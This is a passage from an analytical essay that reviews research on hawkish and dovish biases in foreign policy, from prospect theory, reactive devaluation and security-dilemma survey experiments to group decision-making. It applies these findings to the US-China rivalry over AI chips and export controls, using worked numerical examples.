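Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a two-stage game. They had a 75 percent chance of leaving the first stage with nothing and a 25 percent chance of reaching the second. Before the game began, they had to choose whether the second stage would give them a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45. Seventy-four percent chose the sure $30.

The researchers also offered a simple choice between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45. These are the same odds and prizes as in the two-stage game, since 80 percent of 25 percent is 20 percent, but now 58 percent preferred the $45. In the two-stage game, people chose as if they had already reached the second stage, where the $30 was certain, even though they had a 75 percent chance of never getting there.

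Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in Israel's debate over the Sinai Peninsula, which it captured from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return under the Camp David Accords of 1978. Israeli hawks focused on the territory's certain usefulness if war came and neglected the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. Kahneman and Renshon say decades of peace strongly suggest the hawks were wrong, although a good outcome doesn't prove that the odds were good when Israel took the risk.

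Consider an invented decision about selling advanced chips to China. Without the sales, the chance of war is 10 percent, and the United States would have a 40 percent chance of losing it. The sales would improve China's forces and raise the chance of losing to 50 percent. They would also give China a stake in good relations and cut the chance of war to 7 percent. The overall chance of a lost war is the product of the two figures:

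| | Chance of war | Chance of losing if war comes | Overall chance of a lost war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Sales | 7% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Sales that do less to prevent war | 9% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Sales that do more for China's forces | 7% | 60% | 4.2% |

In the second row, the sales make the United States slightly safer. A hawk can truthfully warn that they would raise the chance of losing a war from 40 to 50 percent, and the warning is persuasive because it assumes that a war happens. A dove who mentions only the fall in the chance of war makes the opposite mistake. In the bottom row, the chance of war falls just as far, but the country is worse off.

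Small changes in these numbers reverse the result. With a 50 percent chance of losing, the sales help only if they bring the chance of war below 8 percent. If they lower the chance of war to 7 percent, they stop helping once the chance of losing exceeds about 57 percent. The two chances may also depend on each other, because a China that expects to win may be readier to fight, so the sales could push the chance of war above 10 percent. American leaders who expected to lose might also back down in a crisis, which would be a serious setback even without a war. On the other hand, a war that the United States won could still be a catastrophe, which is a reason to value a lower chance of war in itself.

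### Reactive devaluation

Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward and colleagues published the peace-plan experiments in 2002. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli government plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Americans who supported Israel thought a hypothetical proposal favored the Palestinians if they believed Palestinians had written it, but considered it evenhanded if they believed Israelis had. The effect also appeared between groups within Israel. Jewish hawks thought a proposal attributed to Yitzhak Rabin's dovish government was bad for Israel and good for the Palestinians, while Israeli Arabs thought the reverse.

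If Beijing proposed that both countries announce any training run above a certain amount of compute, American officials would probably rate the idea lower than if an American laboratory had drafted it. They would also readily listen to a hawk who called it a trap. Chinese officials would probably react the same way to an American draft. Researchers could test this by showing officials the same text attributed to different authors.

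Some of the discount would be reasonable. Knowing who made a proposal helps a reader judge it, especially when its terms are vague or its effects are hard to foresee, and Beijing would probably not propose a reporting threshold that hurt China. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders have a duty to be wary and argue only that they are warier than an unbiased observer would be. But they report only the direction of the differences in the peace-plan experiments, not their size. A difference in ratings shows that authorship mattered to the people judging the plans, but further argument is needed to show that they gave it too much weight.

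### How much the pattern proves

Kahneman and Renshon claim less in the chapter than in the magazine, where they wrote that "all the biases in our list" favor hawks. In the chapter they write that the biases do so "almost without exception", and they end by calling the pattern "intriguing". They noticed it by chance while drawing up a list of biases and found no deep reason for it. They also say that psychology can't predict what a particular government will do. They compare the biases to the patterns that a specialist learns to recognize in tissue under a microscope, and want historians to look for the biases in records of what leaders believed and feared at the time.

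Whether the list holds up depends heavily on how its biases were chosen. Foreign Policy invited the conservative writer Matthew Continetti and the liberal writer Matthew Yglesias to debate the article. In a reply quoted in the Chicago Boyz blog post *We May be Biased Toward Hawks, but We've Become Doves*, Continetti complained that the article examined only four biases closely and mentioned only three experiments. The chapter largely addresses that complaint by covering seven biases and dozens of studies.

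Continetti also objected that doves show the same biases just as often. *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, a summary on the law blog Opinio Juris, gives his example that hawks take an adversary's hostility at face value, while doves do the same with its docility. The economics website Econlib later made a similar criticism of the chapter, which does not examine whether each bias could also produce dovish mistakes.

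If each bias were as likely to favor doves as hawks, all seven would favor hawks by chance only once in 128 times. But the seven are not independent. Loss aversion, risk seeking in losses and pseudo-certainty all come from prospect theory, and counting them as one raises the chance to one in 32. More importantly, both figures are valid only if someone who knew nothing of the hypothesis chose the biases and decided which way each one points, but Kahneman and Renshon, who proposed the hypothesis, did both.

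A fuller list of biases might still favor hawkish advice. Econlib also pointed out that Kahneman and Renshon omit social desirability bias, the tendency to prefer statements that sound good. "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than "Perhaps the other side has reasonable grievances", so leaving this bias out understates the hawks' advantage.

### Errors that favor doves or help cooperation

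Status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing arrangement, is a good candidate for a dovish bias, and Kahneman and Renshon describe it themselves. When Harvard University offered its employees new health plans, existing staff mostly kept their old ones, while new employees with the same options chose differently. Loss aversion helps explain this, because people give more weight to the drawbacks of switching than to the benefits. Going to war is a switch for a country at peace, so loss aversion should make its leaders reluctant to start one, even though it also makes them reluctant to offer concessions. Kahneman and Renshon discuss only the reluctance to concede. In chip policy, status quo bias would have favored continuing to sell chips before Washington introduced its controls, and would favor keeping the controls now.

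The political scientist Eric Grynaviski argues that states are more likely to cooperate, and cooperate more productively, when they wrongly believe they understand each other than when they really do. George Washington University's short account of his work, *Constructive Illusions* (2014), gives American and Soviet cooperation between 1972 and 1979 as his case. Two governments that each assume the other has grasped their position are making a mistake very like the illusion of transparency, which Kahneman and Renshon count as a hawkish bias. The mistake may be more likely to ease an agreement when governments are drafting a text, and to cause a war when they are maneuvering armies.

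The 1930s are the usual example of doves being wrong, and Kahneman and Renshon mention the decade briefly. American Heritage's *Optimism in War*, a historical reply to their article, argues that it deserved far more weight. British and French generals underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939, and statesmen were eager to believe them. The reply also cites George McClellan, a Union general in the American Civil War who repeatedly overestimated his enemy and may have prolonged the war. It accepts that every government in the First World War thought itself less hostile than its adversaries, but argues that some of them were right.

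The British generals are a better example of pessimism than of trust in Hitler. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British leaders knew how weak Britain was and made concessions to buy time for rearmament. If so, appeasement may not have resulted from a dovish bias, even if it was a bad policy. Likewise, a bad embargo need not result from a hawkish bias.

Historical examples can't settle whether hawkish or dovish errors are more common. Yglesias argued in the debate that most decisions to go to war have been mistakes for at least one side, and The American Conservative agreed that hawks must have been wrong a staggering number of times. But a list of wars includes many hawkish failures and omits the crises in which a threat prevented war. A list of aggressors whom others failed to stop is biased against doves, because it omits the rivals who turned out to be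 harmless. A fair count would have to select disputes without regard to how they turned out, and include those that ended quietly.

### Could a hawkish bias be useful?

An inaccurate belief can still help the people who hold it. Hanson, an economist, argued in a letter to *Foreign Policy*, which he reprints in *Disagreement Case Study*, that humans evolved most of their biases because they bring advantages. The best salespeople really believe in their product. A country that overrates its own strength may likewise convince others not to test it. Kahneman and Renshon replied that a level of aggression suited to prehistoric bands of fewer than 100 people need not suit an age of nuclear weapons. Hanson objected that he had never called the biases perfect.

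Hanson was also less sure than the letter suggests. He gave about a 50 percent chance that hawkish bias is mostly an adaptation. He assigned half of that to the possibility that it helps individuals but not their group, because hawkish talk signals loyalty, which leaves about 25 percent for the possibility that it helps the group as a whole. If hawkish advice mainly advances the adviser's career, Kahneman and Renshon's complaint about it still holds.

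Dominic Johnson, who worked on the war game, defends some biases in his book *Strategic Instincts* (2020). According to the summary in *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025), he argues that exaggerating threats encourages people to err on the side of caution, which helps them survive. The reasoning is sound when a missed threat does much more harm than a false alarm. If it does 20 times as much harm, a state should respond whenever the chance of a real threat exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent, even if most of its alarms turn out to be false.

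In a security dilemma, however, a false alarm can frighten a peaceful rival into arming. If that raises the harm of a false alarm from 1 to 10, the threshold rises to 10 in 30, or 33 percent. A cautious state can also prepare for a threat that it correctly considers unlikely, and an accurate estimate helps it notice when the preparations have become more dangerous than the threat. A reader of *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*, an earlier post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, made the related point that a bias is a failure of accuracy even when it brings success.

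### Intuition and deterrence

Rathbun and colleagues tested whether hawkishness comes from quick, intuitive judgment. Their work is more direct evidence than a list of biases from other fields. In June 2023 they asked 1,253 American adults to imagine being president. In the scenario, a hostile country had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbor and ignored an American demand to withdraw them. The hostile country had no nuclear weapons, and its forces were half as strong as the American forces in the region. Participants could keep looking for a diplomatic solution or order airstrikes.

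The researchers told some participants that a rapid response was necessary and asked them to choose within 15 seconds. Others had to wait at least 30 seconds and weigh the advantages and disadvantages. The hurried group took 7 seconds on average and the slow group 43. Haste raised the estimated probability of choosing airstrikes from 21 to 28 percent, so most people still preferred diplomacy. Telling participants that they had already threatened military consequences had a statistically indistinguishable effect.

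The experiment had no group that answered at its own pace, so it can't show whether haste made people more aggressive or the instruction to weigh both sides made them less so. Telling people that a rapid response was necessary may also have made the invasion seem more imminent. The result suggests that quick judgments are more hawkish than slow ones, but it doesn't show that they are worse, because nobody knows which choice was better in this imaginary crisis.

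In a survey of 1,615 American adults in May 2020, people who trusted their hunches were more likely to agree that the United States must demonstrate its resolve and that countries fall to aggressors like dominoes. Enjoyment of hard thinking had no clear relation to either belief. These results connect intuition to the deterrence model itself, not just to a taste for retaliation. However, a correlation can't show that intuition produced the beliefs.

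Rathbun and colleagues then looked for the same pattern among officials. They analyzed 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, more than 142 million words, with a program that measures how similar words are by comparing the words that appear near them. Words such as "hunch" and "feel" were closer to the vocabulary of deterrence, including "credible" and "strength", than words such as "calculate" and "study" were. The difference was 0.10 on a scale much like a correlation. "Calculate" and similar words were closer to words about cooperation, such as "negotiate" and "discuss", by 0.17. Part of this may reflect the type of document more than the writer's way of thinking, since "study", "coordinate" and "discuss" are all common in routine office memos.

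*Shooting From the Hip* had gained a fourth study, of President Ronald Reagan, by the time the Journal of Conflict Resolution published it online in June 2026. Kertzer counts this study as support for the same conclusion. A study of one president can illustrate how intuition might lead to deterrence, but it can't show how often that happens.

Intuition doesn't always favor conflict. *Aggression, fast and slow*, which reports four studies using a game of pre-emptive strikes, notes that most research finds that people cooperate by default in games where both players can gain. It reports that intuition "also favors defensive aggression" when the game involves a threat. An official's first reaction to a Chinese computing cluster may therefore depend on whether a briefing presents it as a business competitor or as a weapon.

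Giving officials more time to think may not be enough to correct a hawkish first reaction. Reflection made the players in Roderick Kramer's computer game more suspicious, while the slow group in the airstrike experiment was more diplomatic. The instructions may explain the difference. Kramer had players think about other people's motives, whereas Rathbun and colleagues had people weigh the merits of their own options. An agency that spends six months on a chip rule could spend that time thinking about the other country's motives or weighing its own options.

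## Do Americans and Chinese misjudge each other's motives in experiments?

In 2016 Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China about the two countries, and published the results in World Politics in 2024. Their participants had a stake in relations between the two countries, unlike the students who judged essays about Castro or priced a coffee mug. The researchers tested for security dilemma thinking, in which people see their own side's moves as defensive and the other side's similar moves as aggressive, without noticing how their own moves look to the other side.

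### The same dispute seen from both countries

The experiments used two imagined conflicts, one in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several neighbors, and one in Hawaii. Abbe reports that both Americans and Chinese attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones. The pattern was stronger in China, and Chinese respondents thought far worse of American intentions than Americans did of Chinese intentions.

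The researchers asked both publics about the same two countries, so they could show that the answers contradicted each other. They couldn't tell which public was closer to the truth, because the conflict was imagined and nobody in it had real motives. Greater suspicion in China also doesn't prove greater bias there. Chinese respondents may have had more reason to be suspicious, since American warships regularly sail through the South China Sea, while Chinese warships rarely come near the American mainland.

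Kertzer, Brutger and Quek argue that international disputes threaten people's identities and goals, and that these threats activate their existing beliefs about conflict. If so, Chinese respondents who felt more threatened would have judged American motives more harshly. Nationalism may also have contributed. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, which summarizes Quek's research, describes parallel surveys on what people mean by patriotism. Most Chinese respondents, but only about a third of Americans, understood it as nationalism, and those who did tended to be more hawkish. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which reanalyzes survey and experimental data from both countries, also found that nationalism was consistently associated with support for hawkish policies, especially among people who saw the other country as hostile. These are correlations, so seeing America as hostile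 could make people more nationalistic just as easily as nationalism could make them see America as hostile.

### How perspective taking can lead to escalation

Perspective taking means imagining a situation from another's point of view. People often recommend it as a cure for the security dilemma, so Kertzer, Brutger and Quek asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before choosing a policy. This made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more willing to escalate in response. The Chinese respondents took the step as a sign of weakness, and imagining the American view strengthened their existing reluctance to see American actions as gestures of trust.

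Taking the other side's perspective can lead people to opposite conclusions if they start with different beliefs about its motives. Suppose Washington suspends a chip rule, and two Chinese officials try to imagine why. One believes that the Americans restrict chips because they are afraid, and imagines their relief if China makes a concession in return. The other believes that they want to hold China down, and imagines them retreating because Chinese pressure hurt. The second official will recommend more pressure. The first official's reasoning follows the spiral model, and the second's follows the deterrence model.

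Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, interprets the experiment similarly, saying that perspective taking could produce escalation or de-escalation depending on what people already believed about the adversary. If so, Americans and Chinese responded differently in 2016 mainly because their prior beliefs differed, and that difference may have shrunk. Abbe notes that the share of Americans who call China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and suspects that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did.

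*Patriotism or Pressure?* reports that perspective taking reduced the preference for escalation. This need not contradict the earlier result, because when two groups respond in opposite directions, their average response can be positive or negative and describes neither group well.

Perspective taking also has mixed effects when no governments are involved. In one experiment, students in Zhejiang, China, decided how much money to send to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the game was cooperative and less when it was competitive, because they assumed that an opponent would not be kind. Jason Pierce and colleagues call perspective taking a "relational amplifier" and found that in competition it made people more willing to lie. But in a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both players took the other's perspective reached more peaceful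 outcomes. They negotiated face to face, so unlike people filling in a survey, they had a chance to learn when they had guessed wrong.

The escalation among Chinese respondents probably doesn't come from an inability to take another person's perspective. In an experiment by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar, students moved objects around a grid as instructed by a partner who couldn't see all the objects. Sixty-five percent of the American students moved a wrong object or had to ask which one the partner meant, while only one Chinese student did, and only once. A similar study found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese participants, so the cultural difference is uncertain. In any case, students could tell from the grid which objects their partner saw, whereas people have to guess at a rival's motives.

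### Trying to understand and succeeding

Researchers can judge the accuracy of such guesses only if they know the right answer, so Landau-Wells studied fears that people could report themselves. In an experiment with 839 participants in the United States, half rated why they personally found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, using nine kinds of harm such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people who were worried about the issue. A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible answers from people who were worried. Landau-Wells then compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers to see how accurate someone could be by chance.

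On average, people guessed better than chance, but only because of those who also considered the issue dangerous. Those who did not consider it dangerous landed within the plausible range less often than random answers did. Their wrong guesses were still closer to that range than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the people they were thinking about. Neither party nor ideology explained the difference, and thinking about the worried people's emotions first did not help.

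An American official who thinks chip controls are harmless to any peaceful country may therefore guess badly at what Beijing fears about them, even after trying hard. The experiment's participants lived in the same country and had no reason to hide their fears, so judging a rival government should be harder. But officials have intelligence reports and colleagues who have studied China for decades, and the participants had neither.

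Other research has found that Westerners misjudge Chinese people, but it examined their values, not their motives. Abbe describes a study in which Shira Mor and colleagues asked American and British students to estimate the values of Chinese students. The American and British students overestimated how strongly the Chinese students put the group before the individual, when the groups' actual values were quite similar. Daniel Ames and colleagues found that Americans who wanted less military activity in the South China Sea generally thought Chinese citizens wanted China to escalate. Americans who saw Chinese people as similar to themselves tended to assume that Chinese people shared their preferences, while those who saw little similarity relied more on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and eager to dominate. Researchers could check either assumption by surveying Chinese citizens,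 but they can't use a survey to establish what the Politburo wants.

### Four reassuring facts

If people exaggerate the threat from a rival, reminding them of reasons for calm might help. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested this with parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four considerations that, according to theorists, make the security dilemma less severe. All four look different when the rivalry is over AI:

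| Consideration | Why it might reduce fear | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable | A state can defend itself without alarming others | The same servers can serve either purpose |
| The two economies depend on each other | A conflict would cost both sides dearly | Export controls reduce that dependence |
| Both sides have nuclear weapons | Neither can attack without risking destruction | Deterrence may hold whichever side leads in AI |
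| The dilemma is reciprocal | The rival may be arming because it is afraid too | Chinese purchases may be a response to American controls |

None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat in either country. Bell and Quek conclude that security dilemma thinking is relatively hard to change, at least between the United States and China.

A single survey prompt is little exposure compared with years of news about the other country. Most people also know that both countries have nuclear weapons, so they may have already taken this into account before being reminded. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that brief reminders reassure people than against the theories. Jervis was writing about the circumstances in which governments act, and did not claim that mentioning them would calm the public. An agreement that let each country verify how the other used its largest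 computing clusters would change those circumstances.

Economic ties did make a difference in a smaller experiment. *War or peace* reports two studies using a game in which players could strike first against another person, with real rewards that depended on their choices. In the first, 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students played against one another. Chinese and Japanese students struck first more often against each other and against Americans than against their compatriots. In the second, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews in which experts presented economic ties between the United States and China as either good or bad. Those who saw the favorable interviews struck first against Chinese players less often, but their behavior toward Japanese players did not change. The unfavorable interviews made people angrier about China's rise and more willing to strike.

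The interviews may have worked because a televised expert is more persuasive than a survey prompt. People may also become less willing to attack without feeling less threatened, perhaps because they think a war would be too damaging. The study had only 127 participants, so its result needs repeating before it provides much evidence against Bell and Quek's. Still, the players' first strikes were mostly defensive, which fits Jervis's point about the fear of being exploited.

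### Does power make a country more suspicious?

Both governments hope that a lead in AI will make them safer. Caleb Pomeroy, who also worked on the airstrike experiment, argued in the journal International Organization in 2025 that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. Psychologists have found that powerful people pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feelings and stereotypes. Pomeroy expected people who think their country is strong to do the same, and their intuitions to lean toward suspicion.

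In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbor would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All of them read that the neighbor had a 10 percent chance of eventually using nuclear weapons against them. Some led a country much more powerful than the neighbor, with a 90 percent chance of destroying the program in an attack, while others led a country of similar power, with a 10 percent chance. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants leading the more powerful country rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher, and their support for an attack was higher by about as much. Power had a larger effect on people who already thought that other countries had aggressive intentions toward China.

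Pomeroy repeated the experiment in May 2024 with 1,434 adults in the United States and added a weak country, whose attack had a 5 percent chance of success. The neighbor's motives were now explicitly unclear. Leading the powerful country instead of the weak one changed the average answers as follows:

| Judgment | Scale | Effect of power |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor probably has aggressive intentions | 7 points | +0.24 |
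| Other countries nearby will soon develop nuclear weapons too | 7 points | +0.15 |
| Support for attacking the suspected nuclear sites | 10 points | +1.21 |
| Risky military action now is better than possible losses later | 7 points | +0.96 |
| The situation is urgent | 7 points | +0.37 |
| Confidence in one's own assessment of the threat | 10 points | +0.45 |

The largest effect, on support for an attack, can be explained without bias. If a failed attack leaves the danger unchanged, attacking cuts the chance of a nuclear strike from 10 percent to 1 percent for the powerful country, but only to 9.5 percent for the weak one. Similarly, an American official who thinks chip controls will cripple Chinese AI has a better reason to support them than one who thinks they will barely slow it, even if both are equally afraid of China.

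This also weakens Pomeroy's explanation. Pomeroy combined the last three judgments in the table into a measure of intuitive thinking and found that it accounted for all of power's effect on perceived aggressive intentions. But preferring to act now is partly a reasonable response to a 90 percent chance of success. Two other results are better evidence for the role of intuition. People who generally trust their hunches scored higher on all three judgments, whichever country they led. In a separate experiment about a future crisis over Taiwan, Americans under time pressure were more likely to consider China a serious threat with aggressive aims.

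The small rise in perceived aggressive intentions is more informative, because everyone read the same 10 percent figure. Even so, a careful reader could have judged the intentions differently, because a country that pursues a bomb next to a far stronger neighbor, which could probably destroy the program, is taking a great risk and may seem more determined. But it may also be more frightened, which would be a reason to rate its intentions as less aggressive. The rise also contrasts with an earlier experiment by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, in which participants who led a stronger country saw less of a military threat.

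Pomeroy looked for the same pattern in interviews that other researchers had conducted in 2020 with 245 members of the Russian elite in Moscow, including officials, legislators, military officers, journalists and business people. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. For NATO and Ukraine, each one-unit rise on an index of perceived Russian power was associated with a 0.18-point increase in perceived threat on a five-point scale. This is a correlation, and two of the questions asked how Russia's power had changed since Vladimir Putin became president. Someone who accepted the government's account of those years might well both think Russia had grown stronger and fear the West. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but that is only a rough measure of such loyalty.

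The archival evidence comes from the 300 volumes of American diplomatic records that Rathbun and colleagues also used. In these records, words for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. In March 1970, for example, President Richard Nixon told the National Security Council that the United States was the strongest nation in the world, and at the same meeting a senior defense official listed a series of worries about Soviet missiles. But officials who meet to compare two arsenals will talk about their own strength and the enemy's threat regardless of how they feel. The list of words for power also includes "capability", a standard term in assessments of enemy forces.

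Pomeroy concludes that building up American power relative to China will probably make Americans more afraid of China. The experiments support this only weakly, because the effects on perceived threat were small and the scenario involved nuclear weapons. A lead in computing power might not feel like the scenario's 90 percent chance of success, and many people in Washington don't believe the American lead is secure. Still, Pomeroy's argument gives reason to doubt that Washington will relax once it is far enough ahead.

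### What opinion polls ask

A Chinese poll reported in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* offers some indirect support for Pomeroy. Among respondents who thought China had the stronger economy, 25 percent wanted China to actively limit American power, compared with 15 percent overall. Among those who thought the American economy was stronger, 32 percent favored friendly cooperation, compared with 23 percent overall. Respondents who were more confident in China's economy were therefore more likely to favor a tougher policy. They were not necessarily more fearful, because people may recommend limiting American power only when they think China can do it.

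The poll also found that 57 percent of Chinese considered a conflict with the United States over Taiwan a major threat, and 55 percent said the same of economic competition with the United States. Yet 71 percent thought that trade between the two countries did more to strengthen China's security than to weaken it. In the American polling that Abbe cites, 71 percent had an unfavorable view of China in 2026 and 60 percent called it a competitor. The share with a favorable view had recovered from 14 percent in 2023 to 27 percent.

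These questions measure fear, dislike and policy preferences toward the other country in general, not toward its AI program. Even asking whether China's AI is a threat would not show which motive people attribute to China, because a person could answer yes believing either that China wants to dominate Asia or that a frightened China might do something rash. A better question would describe an order for several thousand AI servers and ask whether the buyer's main purpose was commercial growth, insurance against losing suppliers or preparation for coercion. Half the respondents in each country would read that the buyer was a Chinese carrier, and half that it was an American one. If respondents in both countries chose coercion more often for the other country's carrier, the researchers would have found security dilemma thinking about AI. They would still have to ask how much of the difference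 was justified, since the two carriers work under different governments.

### From citizens to officials

Citizens don't set chip policy, but their opinions can make compromise politically risky for leaders. In a survey experiment in China in 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested reactions to a leader who made concessions in a crisis. Approval rose if the leader accepted United Nations mediation or pointed to the harm conflict would do to China's development. It fell, especially among nationalists and hawks, if the leader backed down under American military threats. A Chinese leader who correctly judged an American threat to be defensive might still find it hard to give way.

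The most systematic study of whether officials make the same errors as citizens is Kertzer's meta-analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments, in which researchers tried the same treatment on political elites and on ordinary people. Kertzer concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. The analysis also covered 12 waves of foreign policy opinion surveys over 43 years. Elites and the public often disagreed in these surveys, but much of the disagreement came from differences in the groups' basic makeup rather than from the elites' expertise. If elites are older or more educated than the public, for example, they may hold different opinions for that reason alone.

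This makes it harder to dismiss the experiments just because they used ordinary people. But any particular result, such as the escalation by Chinese respondents who imagined the American view, may not hold for officials. Two groups can also respond alike to a treatment while starting from different beliefs, and an official who has negotiated with the other country may start with a much better idea of what it wants.

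Elites misjudge even their fellow citizens, whose views are easy to learn because pollsters publish them every year. Kertzer and four colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they stereotyped the public, and much less because they assumed it agreed with them.

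Using imaginary crises may be less of a problem than it appears. When Kertzer and other colleagues repeated well-known survey experiments with more and less hypothetical scenarios, they found no evidence that making a scenario more hypothetical substantively changed the results. Adding contextual detail weakened the treatments' effects, though, and in some situations the results depended on which countries the scenario named. An official with a detailed file on Chinese data centers has far more detail than a survey respondent, so a single prompt or a passing sense of national strength would probably sway the official less.

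## Do advisers and groups correct these biases or pass them on?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people who decided alone, but governments usually make important decisions in meetings. Political scientists call the step from individual to group decisions the aggregation problem. A skeptic can accept that individuals misjudge their rivals and still doubt that this affects foreign policy, because one adviser's error may cancel another's.

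Errors cancel only if the advisers make different ones. Suppose several advisers estimate the chance that Beijing will retaliate against a new chip rule, and the president takes the average. Each estimate contains a bias *b* that all the advisers share, plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of *s*. With *n* advisers, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*.

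If the bias is 10 percentage points and the random error is 15, a single adviser will typically be wrong by about 18 points, and the average of nine advisers by about 11. Adding more advisers cannot bring the error below 10 percentage points, because averaging reduces only the random error.

Voting can make a shared bias worse. If each of five advisers independently has a 60 percent chance of favoring an unwarranted embargo, a majority will favor it 68 percent of the time. Real advisers also talk to each other before they decide, and only experiments can show whether they more often correct a colleague's mistake or adopt it.

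### Three biases tested in groups

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which 3,987 participants made decisions alone, in groups of equals or in groups with a leader.

In one experiment, people took more risks when a choice was framed in terms of losses, and neither kind of group significantly reduced the effect. Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) applied this result to Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. Kertzer told the newspaper that group deliberations "aren't likely to reduce this type of risk-acceptant behavior". A committee might therefore have invaded too, although experimental participants have much less reason to fear their leader than Russian officials do.

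In another experiment, which used a story about a sunken ship, groups were as susceptible as individuals to intentionality bias, which means judging an act more deliberate because its result was worse. In a well-known example that the philosopher Joshua Knobe described in 2003, a company chairman approves a profitable plan without caring how it affects the environment. Most people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally if the plan does harm, but few say the chairman helped it intentionally if the plan does good, although the chairman's attitude is the same in both cases.

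Export controls create many occasions for this bias because they often have unintended effects. Suppose Washington writes a rule against military supercomputers that unexpectedly bankrupts a Chinese maker of medical scanners. Officials in Beijing would probably be surer that Washington meant to hurt the company than if the company had only lost a contract. Severity can be evidence of intent, since someone who wants to do damage usually does more of it. But observers make a mistake when they infer intent from severity even though an accident could easily have done the same damage.

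The experiment closest to the AI rivalry was about a trade proposal between the United States and China. It tested for reactive devaluation, the habit of valuing a proposal less because an adversary made it. This effect had appeared in the Israeli peace-plan experiments, but it did not appear in two of the three conditions of the trade experiment.

The subject of the proposals may explain the difference. Someone judging a peace plan may assume that one side's gain in land or security is the other's loss, whereas a trade agreement can benefit both countries. Americans also disagree about trade with China, and some may have distrusted a proposal from their own government as much as one from Beijing. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a proposal to limit AI chips. If people devalue proposals mainly when they feel threatened, labeling a proposal as Chinese should lower their opinion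 of it more when it concerns chips than when it concerns farm goods.

Because the experiment didn't find reactive devaluation, it can't show whether group discussion reduces it. The evidence that groups pass on hawkish biases is therefore stronger for loss framing and intentionality bias. Even for those two, the lack of a significant reduction doesn't prove that groups have no effect. Each group makes only one decision, so an experiment with thousands of participants produces far fewer group decisions than individual ones, which makes a reduction harder to detect.

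Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Inviting a wider range of people to a meeting on chip policy probably won't correct a mistake that most of them share, though it may have other advantages.

### First impressions and new evidence

In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes asked individuals and groups to judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm despite the losses it may suffer, and then gave them new information. Some of it described costly signals, which are actions that a bluffing state would hesitate to take because they are expensive or hard to reverse. Groups started with significantly higher estimates of resolve than individuals did, and then changed their estimates less.

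A high estimate of an adversary's resolve can lead to either hawkish or conciliatory advice. An official who is sure that Beijing will carry out a threat to cut off an important material might recommend harsh measures, thinking mild ones will fail, or might recommend a concession. But groups could be slow to notice that an adversary is ready to compromise.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two findings combine. A lone official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing will carry out its threat, and a committee puts the chance at 60 percent. A new signal should either halve or double the odds. The official applies Bayes' rule fully, but the committee gives the signal only half its proper weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of the correct factor.

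| | Before the signal | After a sign that Beijing is wavering | After a sign that Beijing is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official working alone | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| Committee | 60% | 51% | 68% |

After a firm signal, the committee and individuals nearly agree. After a sign of wavering, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 18. A committee like this would differ from individuals mainly in missing good news. Its judgment could still be better if individuals tend to overreact to a single signal, but comparing groups with individuals can't show whether they do.

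In an experiment with an objective measure of accuracy, groups did worse than individuals. Gangadharan and Grossman report in *Are more heads more motivated than one?* that both started with similar beliefs, but groups became more pessimistic and less accurate over time. Groups with stronger self-serving motives to reach a convenient conclusion exchanged more messages and were less attached to the first proposal, so long discussions and a willingness to abandon an opening position may not indicate careful thought.

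A group's rules for deciding also affect how aggressive it is. Suppose each of five officials independently has a 30 percent chance of favoring retaliation. A majority will favor it about 16 percent of the time. Retaliation will almost never happen if all five must agree to it, but it will happen 83 percent of the time if all five must agree to restraint. This example assumes that officials ignore how the others will vote. *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) allows for strategic voting and for rivals who may bluff. It concludes that deciding collectively can increase or reduce bluffing and lead to different levels of aggression, depending on what each side stands to gain or lose. The paper's experimental results broadly fitted this theory, so groups aren't more aggressive than individuals under every rule.

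### How much advisers matter

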